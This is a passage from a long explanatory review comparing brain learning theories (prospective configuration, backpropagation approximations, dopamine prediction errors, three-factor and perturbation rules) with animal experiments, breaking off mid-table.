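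Song and colleagues also tested credit assignment by training a small network on a random pattern, reversing the sign of every weight connected to one hidden neuron, and training it again. The network recovered faster with settling than with backpropagation, and with settling a larger share of the total weight change went to the reversed weights.

### How far this is from gradient descent

In the river example, the settled update to (w, a, b) points 23 degrees away from steepest descent on the loss, so it still reduces the loss. Because h minimizes the energy when the weights change, the update is exactly steepest descent on a different quantity, the energy that remains after settling. For networks without response curves, this energy is ½rᵀS⁻¹r, whereas the ordinary loss is ½rᵀr. Both are zero when the predictions are perfect. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Theoretical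 Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* that settled learning converges to points where the ordinary loss is also flat.

Shrinking the error doesn't remove the difference between the two rules, because the formula for S contains only weights. Suppose the river is only slightly quieter than expected, at 0.99. The hidden unit barely moves, settling at 0.997, yet the update points 30 degrees away from steepest descent, a larger angle than when the sound was missing altogether. So good predictions alone would not make a brain learn more like backpropagation.

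The rules do converge when the outcome pulls only weakly on the output units, as in Whittington and Bogacz's approximation and in equilibrium propagation. They also converge when the weights between the hidden units and the output are small. If a and b were 0.1, the two updates for a slight error in the sound would be less than one degree apart. The updates would also point in the same direction if the sound and the smell were both slightly fainter than expected by the same amount, because lowering the shared hidden unit would reduce both errors.

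*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* interprets settling as an approximate trust-region method. Such methods limit each step to a region where their approximation of the loss is reliable, and use the curvature of the loss to choose the direction. Engineers already use related methods with backpropagation. Settling is unusual mainly because it gets some of the same benefit from signals between neighbouring units.

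The distinction between approximating backpropagation and prospective configuration is therefore not sharp. Song and colleagues count a network as prospective if the outcome's arrival shifts its hidden activity in the same direction as learning has shifted it by the next trial. The river network qualifies, since h drops from 1 to 2/3 when the outcome arrives and is 5/6 on the next visit. O'Reilly's 1996 learning rule also qualifies, although he presents it as an approximation of backpropagation.

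### Tests on standard learning problems

Song and colleagues compared settling with backpropagation on problems that resemble those animals face. Most tests used small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories and a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. They chose the best learning rate for each method separately and usually repeated each run ten times.

| Problem | Set-up | Settling compared with backpropagation |
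|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | A weight change after every picture | Faster learning and lower final error |
| Two alternating tasks | Five categories each, sharing the same five outputs, with four weight changes per turn | Less forgetting and faster relearning |
| Changing labels | New meanings for five of the ten outputs after every 64 passes through the data | A particularly large advantage |
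| Few examples | Fewer training pictures in each category | Lower error |
| Deep networks | Up to 15 layers, with 60 pictures per category | An advantage that grows with depth |
| Colour photographs | A larger image-recognition network and ten categories | Lower error |
| Learning from rewards | Three simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole | Higher total reward |

Backpropagation benefited more from averaging its weight changes over a batch of pictures. Animals usually have to learn from events as they happen, so the results for single examples are the most relevant to brains.

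The advantage may not carry over to large networks. The standard network misclassified about 12% of the clothing pictures. Song and colleagues deliberately kept it small because the best large networks of this type exceed 95% accuracy whichever rule trains them. Using a small network is a reasonable way to expose a difference between the rules, but it also suggests that extra neurons can make the difference unimportant. The cortex has many neurons, but it also has to learn far more than ten kinds of clothing, so the difference might still matter there.

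The test on colour photographs didn't use full settling either. To save time, the researchers changed the weights at each of 16 settling steps, and they also gave backpropagation 16 weight changes per batch. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* describes this kind of learning as still approximating backpropagation. The result is therefore weaker evidence for prospective configuration than the tests on clothing.

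Oliviers and colleagues later trained networks with 20 units per layer to copy a random linear mapping, and the settling networks again needed fewer updates to learn. Small networks with nonlinear response curves showed similar benefits when trained to reproduce images. The work comes from the same Oxford group, and its theory covers only linear networks, so it is more an explanation of the original results than an independent test of them.

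### What people and rats learn about absent things

Song and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which people and animals seemed to learn about absent stimuli. Under backpropagation, if a stimulus is absent and its units are silent, the weights leading out of them cannot change. With settling, the outcome can activate those units through existing connections.

James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert had people move a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without force, the experimenters gave a single trial that combined the red background with the force previously paired with blue. They measured how much people corrected for the force on blue trials just before and just after that trial.

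This trial affected people's responses to blue more than a trial that paired blue with the "wrong" force did, so they had not linked forces only to colours. Song and colleagues modelled the task with one hidden unit for each context. In the network that settled its activity before changing its weights, the familiar force partly activated the blue unit through a connection formed in training, so the unit's outgoing weights changed. In the backpropagation network, the blue unit stayed at zero and its outgoing weights did not change. Both results also held in fully connected networks with 32 hidden neurons.

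Michael Kaufman and Robert Bolles reported a similar effect in rats in 1981. Some rats received a shock with a noise, and others received it with a noise and a light together. The experimenters then played the noise alone and measured how much of the time the rats froze. Rats trained with both stimuli froze less, because they had learned to predict the shock partly from the light, and both learning rules reproduce this. A third group was also trained with both stimuli and then saw the light repeatedly without a shock. These rats froze more at the noise than the second group, although they hadn't heard it in the meantime.

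A small calculation shows how settling produces this. Suppose that after training, the noise and the light each contribute 0.5 to the predicted shock. Each has its own hidden unit, with weights of about 0.71 leading in and out. The light then appears alone, and no shock follows. As the network settles, the noise's hidden unit drops from 0 to −0.18 and the output error becomes −0.25. Their product is positive, so the weight leading out of the noise's hidden unit grows. At a learning rate of 0.5, the fear predicted from the noise rises from 0.50 to 0.52, whereas backpropagation leaves it at 0.50. This result depends on activity below zero, which Song and colleagues suggest could correspond to firing below a neuron's resting rate.

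The remaining experiment, by Alan Hampton, Peter Bossaerts and John O'Doherty, used brain scans. People chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay, and from time to time the two options switched odds. The experimenters measured a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that tracks how much reward a person expects. After a loss, the signal was lower if the person stayed with the same option and higher if they switched, so a loss on one option had evidently raised the reward they expected from the other.

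Song and colleagues modelled this with one hidden unit that represents which option is better and has connections of opposite sign to the two options' values. Suppose the hidden unit is at 1, its connection to the chosen option is 1, and a loss arrives, coded as −1. Backpropagation weakens both the input to the hidden unit and its connection to the chosen option, eroding the link between the two options. With settling, the hidden unit first moves to 0, so only the input weakens and the connection doesn't change. After further losses, the hidden unit becomes negative and the connection grows stronger. The network therefore still represents the options as opposites while its estimate of which one is better changes.

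A backpropagation network that already had the opposite connections would also raise the value of the other option after a loss. The difference is whether a network builds and keeps such connections over many noisy trials. That is harder to establish from a brain scan than whether the network can learn about an absent stimulus.

### How strong the behavioural evidence is

All three experiments predate the theory, and the researchers fitted their models to the results. For the stick task, they chose the spread of the starting weights, two learning rates and a scaling factor to match four averages. For the choice task, they again adjusted four quantities to match four averages. For the rats, they fitted a scale and an offset to three averages. A close match is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

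Backpropagation's failures are more informative, because its settings could be adjusted just as freely. In the rat experiment, no learning rate or scaling can make the basic network predict a difference between the two groups trained with both stimuli, since the light-only trials don't change any weight that affects its response to the noise.

But these failures apply to backpropagation networks that represent absence as zero and have no memory. If the rat's brain represented an expected but missing noise as a slightly negative input, backpropagation would also strengthen the noise's weights during the light-only trials. In the stick task, people feel the force while they move, so a network could receive it as an input and activate the blue context before any learning. In the choice task, a network with loops, trained by backpropagation on many reversals, could remember the last outcome in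 its activity and switch without changing a weight. The experiments suggest that brains work out the hidden state of a situation from feedback, but they don't show whether synapses then change by prospective configuration.

In 2026, Jang and colleagues stimulated synapses in mouse hippocampus for 200 milliseconds, at 25 pulses a second in one half of that period and 50 in the other. The synapses strengthened when activity rose between the halves and weakened when it fell. This supports the idea that activity changes before synapses do. It doesn't favour prospective configuration over approximate backpropagation, because O'Reilly's rule uses the same kind of change in activity. Jang and colleagues, who include O'Reilly, present the result as support for a way the brain could approximate backpropagation.

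### The cost of settling

Song and colleagues allowed up to 128 settling steps for each weight change, and the networks typically stopped after about 60. Millidge and colleagues estimate that one step takes about as much computation as a full backward pass.

Sixty steps of size 0.1 amount to six times a unit's basic response time. If that response time is 20 milliseconds in a brain, settling takes about 120 milliseconds, which fits within O'Reilly's 200-millisecond cycle. This estimate is for small networks, but the cortex is deeper and has delays between areas.

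*Efficient Online Learning with Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) points out that a network watching a video needn't settle from scratch for every frame. This shortcut helps least when something surprising happens, which is when there is most to learn. Synapses could avoid the wait by changing throughout settling, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that these changes would become prospective only as the network approached equilibrium.

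### Experiments that could decide

Song and colleagues say they know of no test of the effect in the river example itself. In people or animals that had learned to expect two outcomes from one cue, leaving one out should produce an error signal in the brain region for the outcome that did arrive. Testing this directly is difficult because neuroscientists don't yet know how the cortex represents errors. Activity on the next trial, before any outcome arrives, is easier to interpret because in the model it reflects only the prediction.

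A variation on the rat experiment would be a sharper test. Prospective configuration predicts that pairing the light alone with a stronger shock should also increase fear of the absent noise. The noise's hidden unit would now rise above zero while the error was positive, so their product would again strengthen the weight. In a backpropagation network that coded the missing noise as a negative input, fear of the noise would fall instead, because a negative input and a positive error weaken the weight. If rats froze more at the noise after each treatment, the result would be hard to explain with such a network.

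Another proposed test uses faces and houses, which activate different, well-known regions of the human brain. Suppose a face predicts one drop of water, and a house predicts a drop of water and some food. People then see both and receive the food but no water. Backpropagation gives the face and house units the same error, −2, because they contributed equally to the wrong prediction of water. If activity settles first, the face unit's error is −0.8 and the house unit's is −0.4, because lowering the house unit would spoil the correct prediction of food. The settling view therefore predicts that on the next trial, the response to the house will have dropped less than the response to the face.

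## The view that much brain learning uses coarse or short-range signals

Predictive coding, feedback alignment, activity-difference learning and prospective configuration all give each neuron its own error, passed through as many levels of the cortex as necessary. Other researchers doubt that detailed errors travel that far. They think errors stay close to where they arise, and that the brain does much of its other learning with signals it broadcasts to many neurons at once.

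### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-studied broadcast signal is dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release across large areas of the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys. Unexpected juice caused a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, activity fell below its usual level when the juice was due.

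Peter Dayan and Read Montague noticed that this pattern matches temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton invented in the 1980s. The algorithm keeps an estimate, called the value, of all the reward still to come. Steven Byrnes gives its error formula in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*:

reward prediction error = reward now + value now − previous value

Suppose a bear unexpectedly comes upon a river and catches a salmon, a reward of 1. The bear's estimate of the value of being at the river starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the reward received after each visit.

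| Visit | Error on seeing the river | Error on catching the salmon | Value of the river afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Then one with no salmon | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows reproduce Schultz's results, but the middle rows fit less well. In the formula, the error at the river grows exactly as fast as the error at the salmon shrinks, but in real animals the response to the cue grows faster than the response to the reward fades.

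New evidence from mice supports the theory. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in which Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine axons instead of a natural reward. Certain neurons in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, came to respond to the odour as they would if it predicted water. When the researchers stimulated those neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. The quiet period subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is the comparison in the formula. Untrained mice showed the same response, so the circuit seems to be innate.

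The strength of the burst relative to the inhibition may also determine how patient an animal is. If the burst were 90% as strong, a reward ten steps away would be worth about a third as much as an immediate one.

The result doesn't settle what dopamine does. Vijay Namboodiri told Mesa that the experiment doesn't rule out his rival theory, in which dopamine marks events that are causally linked to a recent one. The group measured the mice's facial expressions rather than their choices, and Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on dopamine.

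### The three-factor rule

The dopamine signal often arrives seconds after the activity that earned the reward, so a synapse needs some record of what it was doing. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, review a family of rules that work like this:

weight change = learning rate × reward signal × trace of recent activity at the synapse

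Three-factor learning rules depend on the activity of the neuron on each side of a synapse and on a reward signal. When both neurons are active, a temporary chemical mark called an eligibility trace forms at the synapse.

Suppose a synapse's trace starts at 1 when the synapse is activated and fades with a time constant of 2 seconds. The sight of the river activates one synapse 3 seconds before a bear catches a salmon, and a passing gull activates a different one 0.5 seconds before the catch. By the time of the catch, the river trace is 0.22 and the gull trace is 0.78. With a reward signal of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the river synapse grows by 0.11 and the gull synapse by 0.39. The gull gets more than three times as much credit, although it had nothing to do with the fish. The bear can learn that the river predicts salmon and the gull doesn't only by visiting the river many times, with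 and without gulls.

*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a review of the evidence, reports that traditional experiments on synapses left out chemicals like dopamine, and that most early experiments that included them bathed the tissue in the chemical continuously. Continuous exposure can show that dopamine matters, but not whether it has to arrive while a trace remains.

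The third factor can differ from neuron to neuron, so evidence for traces doesn't show that the reward signal is coarse. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes e-prop, a rule that Bellec and colleagues derived as an approximation of backpropagation through time. In e-prop, each synapse keeps its own trace and each neuron receives its own signal about the network's error. So even if an experiment confirmed the three-factor rule at every synapse in the cortex, we still wouldn't know whether the cortex uses a scalar or a vector teaching signal.

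### What a single shared signal costs

Suppose the expected sound doesn't arrive, and the river network, with all its weights at 1, learns only from a shared signal. The loss is 0.5 where the bear expected 0, so the signal is −0.5. All three synapses were equally active, so their traces are all 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, every weight falls to 0.75 and both predictions fall to 0.56, even though the smell prediction was right.

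If the river had instead been twice as loud as expected, the loss would also have been 0.5. The rule would have made the same changes, raising the loss to 1.13. Because the signal is the same in both cases, it doesn't indicate which way a synapse should change. That direction has to come from trial and error, with the synapse's trace recording each random variation.

Engineers call this perturbation learning, and Raman and O'Leary's calculation implies that it slows down as the number of weights grows. Werfel, Xie and Seung (2004), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, found that in a network with a single layer of weights, the highest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of quantities varied independently, which can be weights or output neurons. A layer that reads a 28 × 28 pixel digit and has ten outputs contains 7,840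 weights, so learning by varying every weight would be 784 times slower than by varying only the ten output neurons. They also found that at a low enough learning rate, all the methods learn equally fast because the noise averages out. A brain that had to learn slowly anyway, for instance to protect old memories, would therefore lose less by using a shared signal.

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports results for a network that learns to read handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, with about 79,000 weights. At each update, every weight changes temporarily by a random amount, and the resulting change in the loss is the only feedback.

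| Training | Accuracy with one shared signal | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 updates on one picture each | About 63% | About 95% |
| Ten passes through 60,000 pictures | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| 50,000 updates on 1,000 pictures each | 92–93% | About 98% |
| 450,000 updates on 4,000 pictures each | 96.8% | 97.5–98%, reached early |

The last row shows that a shared signal can get close to backpropagation, but only after 1.8 billion picture presentations. At one picture a second, day and night, that would take 57 years. The first row, with one picture per update, is closest to an animal's situation.

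Deeper networks did worse. With five hidden layers, the network reached only 73.1% after ten passes, and its training sometimes collapsed in longer runs. Smaller learning rates and averaging over several random variations made the deeper networks more stable, but Inoue does not report that they ever matched backpropagation.

### What could make up for it

These estimates assume that one number has to train every weight, but a brain could avoid this. In the digit network, only 1,000 of the weights lead to the outputs. If the hidden layer learned useful features without any reward, the shared signal would have about 79 times fewer weights to train. Inoue describes networks like this, in which competition between neurons shapes the hidden layers and random variation trains the output layer.

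Varying neurons rather than synapses also helps. The digit network has 110 neurons after its inputs, and each synapse's share of the credit can be calculated from its input and its neuron's random deviation. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) shows that this gives less noisy estimates of the gradient than varying the weights. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) reports that the time needed to estimate a gradient is proportional to the number of quantities that vary.

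Neurons that tend to be active together are hard to tell apart by their effects. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that removing such correlations speeds up learning by orders of magnitude and, in some settings, brings performance close to backpropagation's. To get the same benefit, the brain would need a mechanism that keeps its neurons' activity uncorrelated while they learn.

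Finally, the brain could give each region its own signal. If 20 regions each had a signal that depended only on what that region did, each signal would train a twentieth of the weights, and by the same scaling learning would be about 20 times faster. The gain disappears if all the signals measure the same thing.

### One-shot learning in the hippocampus

Some learning seems to need no error signal. The hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from inside hippocampal neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. When a previously silent neuron had a plateau potential in its dendrites, either spontaneously or because the researchers triggered it, the neuron fired around that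 place on later laps. This change could happen after a single lap.

The synapses that grew stronger had been active up to several seconds before the plateau, when the neuron wasn't firing. Ordinary Hebbian learning works over tens of milliseconds and can't explain this. The researchers could check the timescale using running speed, because a faster mouse covers more ground in the same time. For every extra 10 centimetres per second during the lap when the plateau occurred, the resulting place field was about 25 centimetres wider. A rule with a 50-millisecond window would have added only half a centimetre.

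Bittner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in slices of hippocampus. They paired stimulation of a neuron's inputs with a plateau only five times. The synapses became about three times as strong when the two coincided. They still strengthened measurably when the input came nearly 4 seconds before the plateau, or more than 2 seconds after it. Because this window extends further before the plateau than after it, the neuron's firing on later laps peaks before the place where the plateau happened, so it can serve as a prediction. A follow-up, *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, shows that the rule can also weaken synapses.

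In their model, each active synapse keeps a slowly fading local mark, the plateau sends a signal through the neuron, and the synapse changes when the mark and the signal overlap. This has the form of the three-factor rule, but the third factor is an event inside one neuron, and the rule doesn't compare an outcome with a target. The researchers speculate that new experiences, rewards and punishments make plateaus more likely. If so, an evaluation would still affect learning, by influencing when plateaus occur.

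The mechanism records what happened but doesn't identify which of many connections across several brain areas caused a mistake. However, the hippocampus replays past experience, so storing an event once could give slower and noisier learning rules elsewhere in the brain many trials from that single event.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes's account of the brain combines coarse rewards with detailed prediction. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it starts with essentially random connections and becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces reflexes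 and hunger and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. In his view, human and squirrel cortexes learn in similar ways, but the human brainstem might reward social status and the squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

The division explains why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome can't build this reaction on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. The steering subsystem therefore has its own visual system, the superior colliculus. For the same reason, it also has no access to learned ideas such as debt or popularity.

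Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever is active in the cortex. If being tickled reliably triggers laughter, an assessor learns which patterns of thought precede the laughter, and in time an abstract joke can trigger it too. Another assessor predicts how good or bad a thought is overall. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors.

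Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in Asterisk, supports the theory but describes its details as far from validated. He cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put its detailed instructions there, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts from random connections. Songbirds provide more direct support for the theory's requirement that reward can depend on a comparison inside the brain and on the social situation. While a young bird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from the tutor's song it remembers. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal.

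In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns mainly by predicting sensory input, which gives it detailed targets that desires lack. A bear that wants to go to the river can only compare how well things went with how well it expected them to go. Byrnes therefore argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that desires change mainly through temporal-difference learning, which he calls "a much cruder tool than gradient descent". This crudeness is his best guess at why people can keep a secret desire for years.

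Comparing reward prediction error with gradient descent confuses an objective with a learning rule. The error determines how far the estimate of value should move, and gradient descent is one way of moving it. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games used both, with a temporal-difference error at the output and backpropagation to assign credit inside the network. On almost any account, the brain learns desires from a signal that is crude in one respect, because a single number sums up how an entire episode went. The evidence on dopamine doesn't settle whether the brain also spreads that number crudely over its synapses.

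### How far errors need to travel

Byrnes once thought that the cortex did nothing like backpropagation, and wrote that this view was about as close to a consensus as systems neuroscience gets. He changed his mind after reading more of O'Reilly's work. A year later, he was fairly convinced that the cortex learns partly from errors, and open to the idea that errors pass up one or perhaps two levels of the cortical hierarchy. They would pass up rather than down because sensory prediction errors arise at the bottom, near the senses. Byrnes doesn't know whether they go further, but notes that the hierarchy isn't much deeper.

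If he is right about the depth, the dispute over long-range errors matters less than it seems. A large language model has dozens of layers, and an error at the output has to travel back to the first one. In a cortex with only a few levels, each making its own predictions, every neuron is close to a source of errors. There is some evidence that such an arrangement can learn abstract features. A reviewer of *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures* noted that the higher levels of its stacked model appear to learn high-level features even though no gradients pass down to the lower levels.

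But counting levels underestimates the depth of the cortex, because its areas are full of loops. Activity that goes round a loop ten times has gone through ten steps of processing, and a mistake at the last step may come from the first. Error signals that reach back only one or two steps would not correct the first step unless a trace at the synapse or a replayed memory linked it to the mistake. If error signals are short-range, then rare events should have little effect on habits of thought that depend on areas far from the senses.

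Dopamine also does more than send one number to the whole brain. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* notes that although many dopamine neurons seem to signal reward prediction errors, others do different things, and some fire during unpleasant experiences. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk, and each kind signals to different compartments of the region where the fly learns associations. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, Byrnes suggests that in parts of the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, a dopamine signal teaches a single output, such as when to flinch, and that 47 such signals could teach 47 outputs.

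These findings place the brain's teaching signals somewhere between a single scalar and a full vector, but not close to backpropagation. Even if a human brain had a thousand separate signals, each would have to train about a hundred billion of its roughly hundred trillion synapses. A brain with so few signals could learn well only if it had already learned most of what it needed through prediction.

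## What recordings from learning animals show

Recordings made during learning should look different if the brain broadcasts a few teaching signals than if it sends each neuron its own error. Theories of how the brain learns also disagree about whether neurons' activity shifts before their synapses change, whether some neurons only signal errors, and whether all of a neuron's synapses follow the same learning rule.

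| Account | Teaching signal | Does activity shift before synapses change? | Separate error neurons? | Rules within one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding that matches backpropagation | One per neuron | Yes, but learning uses the activity from before the shift | Yes, unless dendrites hold the errors | One |
| Feedback alignment | One per neuron | No | A separate pathway of some kind | One |
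| Activity differences, including O'Reilly's theory | One per neuron | Yes | No | One |
| Errors in dendrites or bursts | One per neuron | No, the neuron's output hardly changes | No | May differ between its parts |
| Prospective configuration | One per neuron | Yes, and learning uses the settled activity | Yes in its predictive coding form | One |
| Broadcast reward | One shared by many neurons | No | No | One or several |

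The predictions in the last column are the loosest, because no theory forbids a neuron from having a second rule. The predictions about teaching signals are much more specific, but they are hard to test. To recognise a neuron's own error signal, an experimenter must know whether more activity in that neuron would improve or worsen performance, and nobody knows this during natural behaviour.

### Opposite signals for opposite roles

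Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by using a brain-computer interface, a device that turns the activity of chosen neurons directly into something the animal can see. This let the researchers decide what effect each of those neurons had. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers here come from the January 2025 preprint.

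Six mice watched a striped pattern on a screen while a microscope recorded neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. In each mouse, the researchers picked eight or ten pyramidal cells and split them at random into two equal groups, "up" and "down". The angle of the stripes depended on the difference between the two groups' average activity, with up neurons turning the stripes towards a target angle and down neurons turning them away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the mouse's ordinary activity would have reached it about half the time.

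The mice succeeded on 63% of trials in the first eight days and 80% in the next six. Neurons from the two groups lay side by side and had been equally active at the start, so a mouse couldn't improve just by becoming more alert. Over the two weeks, the up neurons stayed roughly as active as before, while the down neurons became less active.

The researchers used a fluorescent indicator to measure each neuron's activity at two points on its main dendrite. The lower point, close to the cell body, stood in for the neuron's output, and the upper point was just below the branches that receive feedback. The two points usually lit up together, but not always in the same proportion. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line that gave the usual size of the upper signal for each size of the lower one, then measured how far each event's upper signal was above or below the line. This difference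 is the residual. If a lower signal of 10 usually goes with an upper signal of 8, an upper signal of 11 gives a residual of +3, which means the dendrite has amplified the event. Because of how the line is fitted, the residual is uncorrelated with the size of the lower signal across events.

These residuals contained some information about the task. A classifier using the residuals of all the recorded neurons in the two seconds after a trial's outcome could tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones 63% of the time, compared with 52% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Using residuals from the two seconds before the outcome, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 49% with shuffled labels. These effects are small but consistent over 83 sessions.

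The main test compared moments when the stripes moved towards the target with moments when they moved away. If all the neurons had received one shared signal, their dendrites should have amplified events at the same moments, but they didn't. The table gives the average residuals in standardised units.

| Neurons | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Down | −0.14 | 0.05 |
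| Up, dendrites inhibited | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Down, dendrites inhibited | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The signals in the two groups moved in opposite directions in all six mice. The pattern held even among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions, so the dendritic signals did not simply reflect the cells' output. The signs of the signals also predicted how the neurons' overall activity changed during training. This is a correlation, but one would expect it from a teaching signal.

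To test whether learning needs these signals, Francioni and colleagues used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch on inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex. These neurons suppress the upper dendrites of the cells below. The difference between the up and down groups disappeared (lower half of the table), and the mice did not learn the task. They succeeded on 51% of trials early in training and 56% late, neither reliably above chance.

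However, besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut the rate of events in the cell bodies by about four fifths. The researchers set the target using ordinary activity measured with the light on, so the task was still possible. But nearly silent neurons may learn badly for many reasons. A cleaner experiment would flip the sign of the dendritic signal in a few cells without changing how much they fire, and test whether those cells learned the wrong thing.

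### How far the result reaches

Mark Harnett, who led the research, called the result the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The result is strong evidence against the idea that learning relies only on a single number broadcast to all neurons, at least in this area and this task. It most supports theories that put errors in dendrites, because the signals were where those theories predicted and were partly independent of the neuron's output. Feedback alignment and the version of predictive coding that stores errors in dendrites also remain possible.

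The signals differed somewhat from those backpropagation would produce. As long as the stripes were short of the target, more activity in an up neuron would have helped, so under backpropagation its error would have been positive whether the stripes were approaching or drifting away, and a down neuron's error would have been negative in both cases. Francioni and colleagues found that the measured signals instead changed sign with the direction of movement, because they followed the rate of change of the error, not the error itself.

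Suppose synapses strengthened whenever the dendrite amplified an event and weakened whenever it attenuated one. The signals would then correctly favour the up neurons over the down neurons while the error was falling, but wrongly favour the down neurons while it was rising. Averaged across the table's two columns, both groups come out at about −0.05. For the mice to learn from these signals, something else would have to control when synapses can change, for instance by making them more changeable while the error is falling. The researchers suggest that the results might also fit target propagation, since the dendrites seemed to carry a target for their own cell body.

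The neurons in this experiment also drove the outcome directly, so each needed only a signal with the right sign. They correspond to the sound and smell units in the river network, whereas the hard case for credit assignment is the hidden unit. Francioni and colleagues say further work must establish whether the cortex calculates errors separately at each level or passes them from one level to the next. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from the local circuit.

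Neurons with no direct influence on the stripes showed the same opposite patterns in their dendrites if their activity tended to go along with that of the up or down neurons. This may mean that credit reached cells that affect the outcome indirectly. But the signals could also be sent to whole groups of cells that tend to fire together, which would make them less precise than a separate signal for each neuron.

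### Changes in neurons that act earlier

In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) trained ten mice to bring a water spout within reach by raising the activity of one neuron in the motor cortex, with a new neuron chosen each day. By the fortieth trial of a session, that neuron's response had grown 2.2-fold, while most of the several hundred neurons around it changed little.

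At the end of each day, the researchers used light to stimulate 100 small groups of neurons, about 20 times each, and recorded how the other neurons responded. Comparing the responses on consecutive days showed which connections had changed. In simulations, changes in which neurons fired together predicted changes in their connections when synapses within the motor cortex were learning, but not when learning happened only in the inputs from elsewhere. The mice showed this relationship, which means that at least some of the learning happened within the motor cortex. The correlation was only 0.06 over about 82,000 pairs, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, although measurements of this kind are very noisy.

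Daie and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated in neurons active before the trial began, which seem to prepare the network for what follows. They had expected stronger connections from neurons active just before the reward, when the spout was moving fastest. They also built a small model network with the same kinds of change, and its chosen neuron became active enough to move the spout.

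This experiment is closer to the hidden-unit problem than the one with the stripes, because the preparatory neurons affect the reward only through other neurons. Daie and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the brain assigns credit precisely and picks these neurons because small changes to them have large effects later. The other is that these neurons are more open to change, for instance because they receive more of some chemical signal, in which case a broadcast reward would be enough. Recording dendrites in the preparatory neurons during learning could help decide between the explanations, because only the first requires the neurons' teaching signals to depend on how each neuron affects the one that moves the spout.

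A conference abstract that models the same kind of experiment gives some support to a simple reward signal. *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* (Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the exact gradient of performance and drops every term that depends on information unavailable at the synapse. This leaves a three-factor rule whose third factor is a reward signal. The rule matched the changes in activity and connections better than many other three-factor rules did. Because the comparison included only three-factor rules, it doesn't show that a reward signal explains the data better than neuron-specific errors would.

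The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Daie's mice learned within minutes in the motor cortex, while Francioni's learned over two weeks in a different area.

### Rising and falling activity at the synapse

These recordings don't show what an individual synapse does with a teaching signal. Jang and colleagues used slices of mouse hippocampus to test O'Reilly's proposal that synapses respond to the change between prediction and outcome. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron and injected current into the neuron. In two of their four patterns, the stimulation and the current changed together halfway through the 200-millisecond window. After ten windows, they followed the strength of the connection for up to 45 minutes.

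| Pulses a second, first half then second half | Strength after 30–35 minutes | Standard error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
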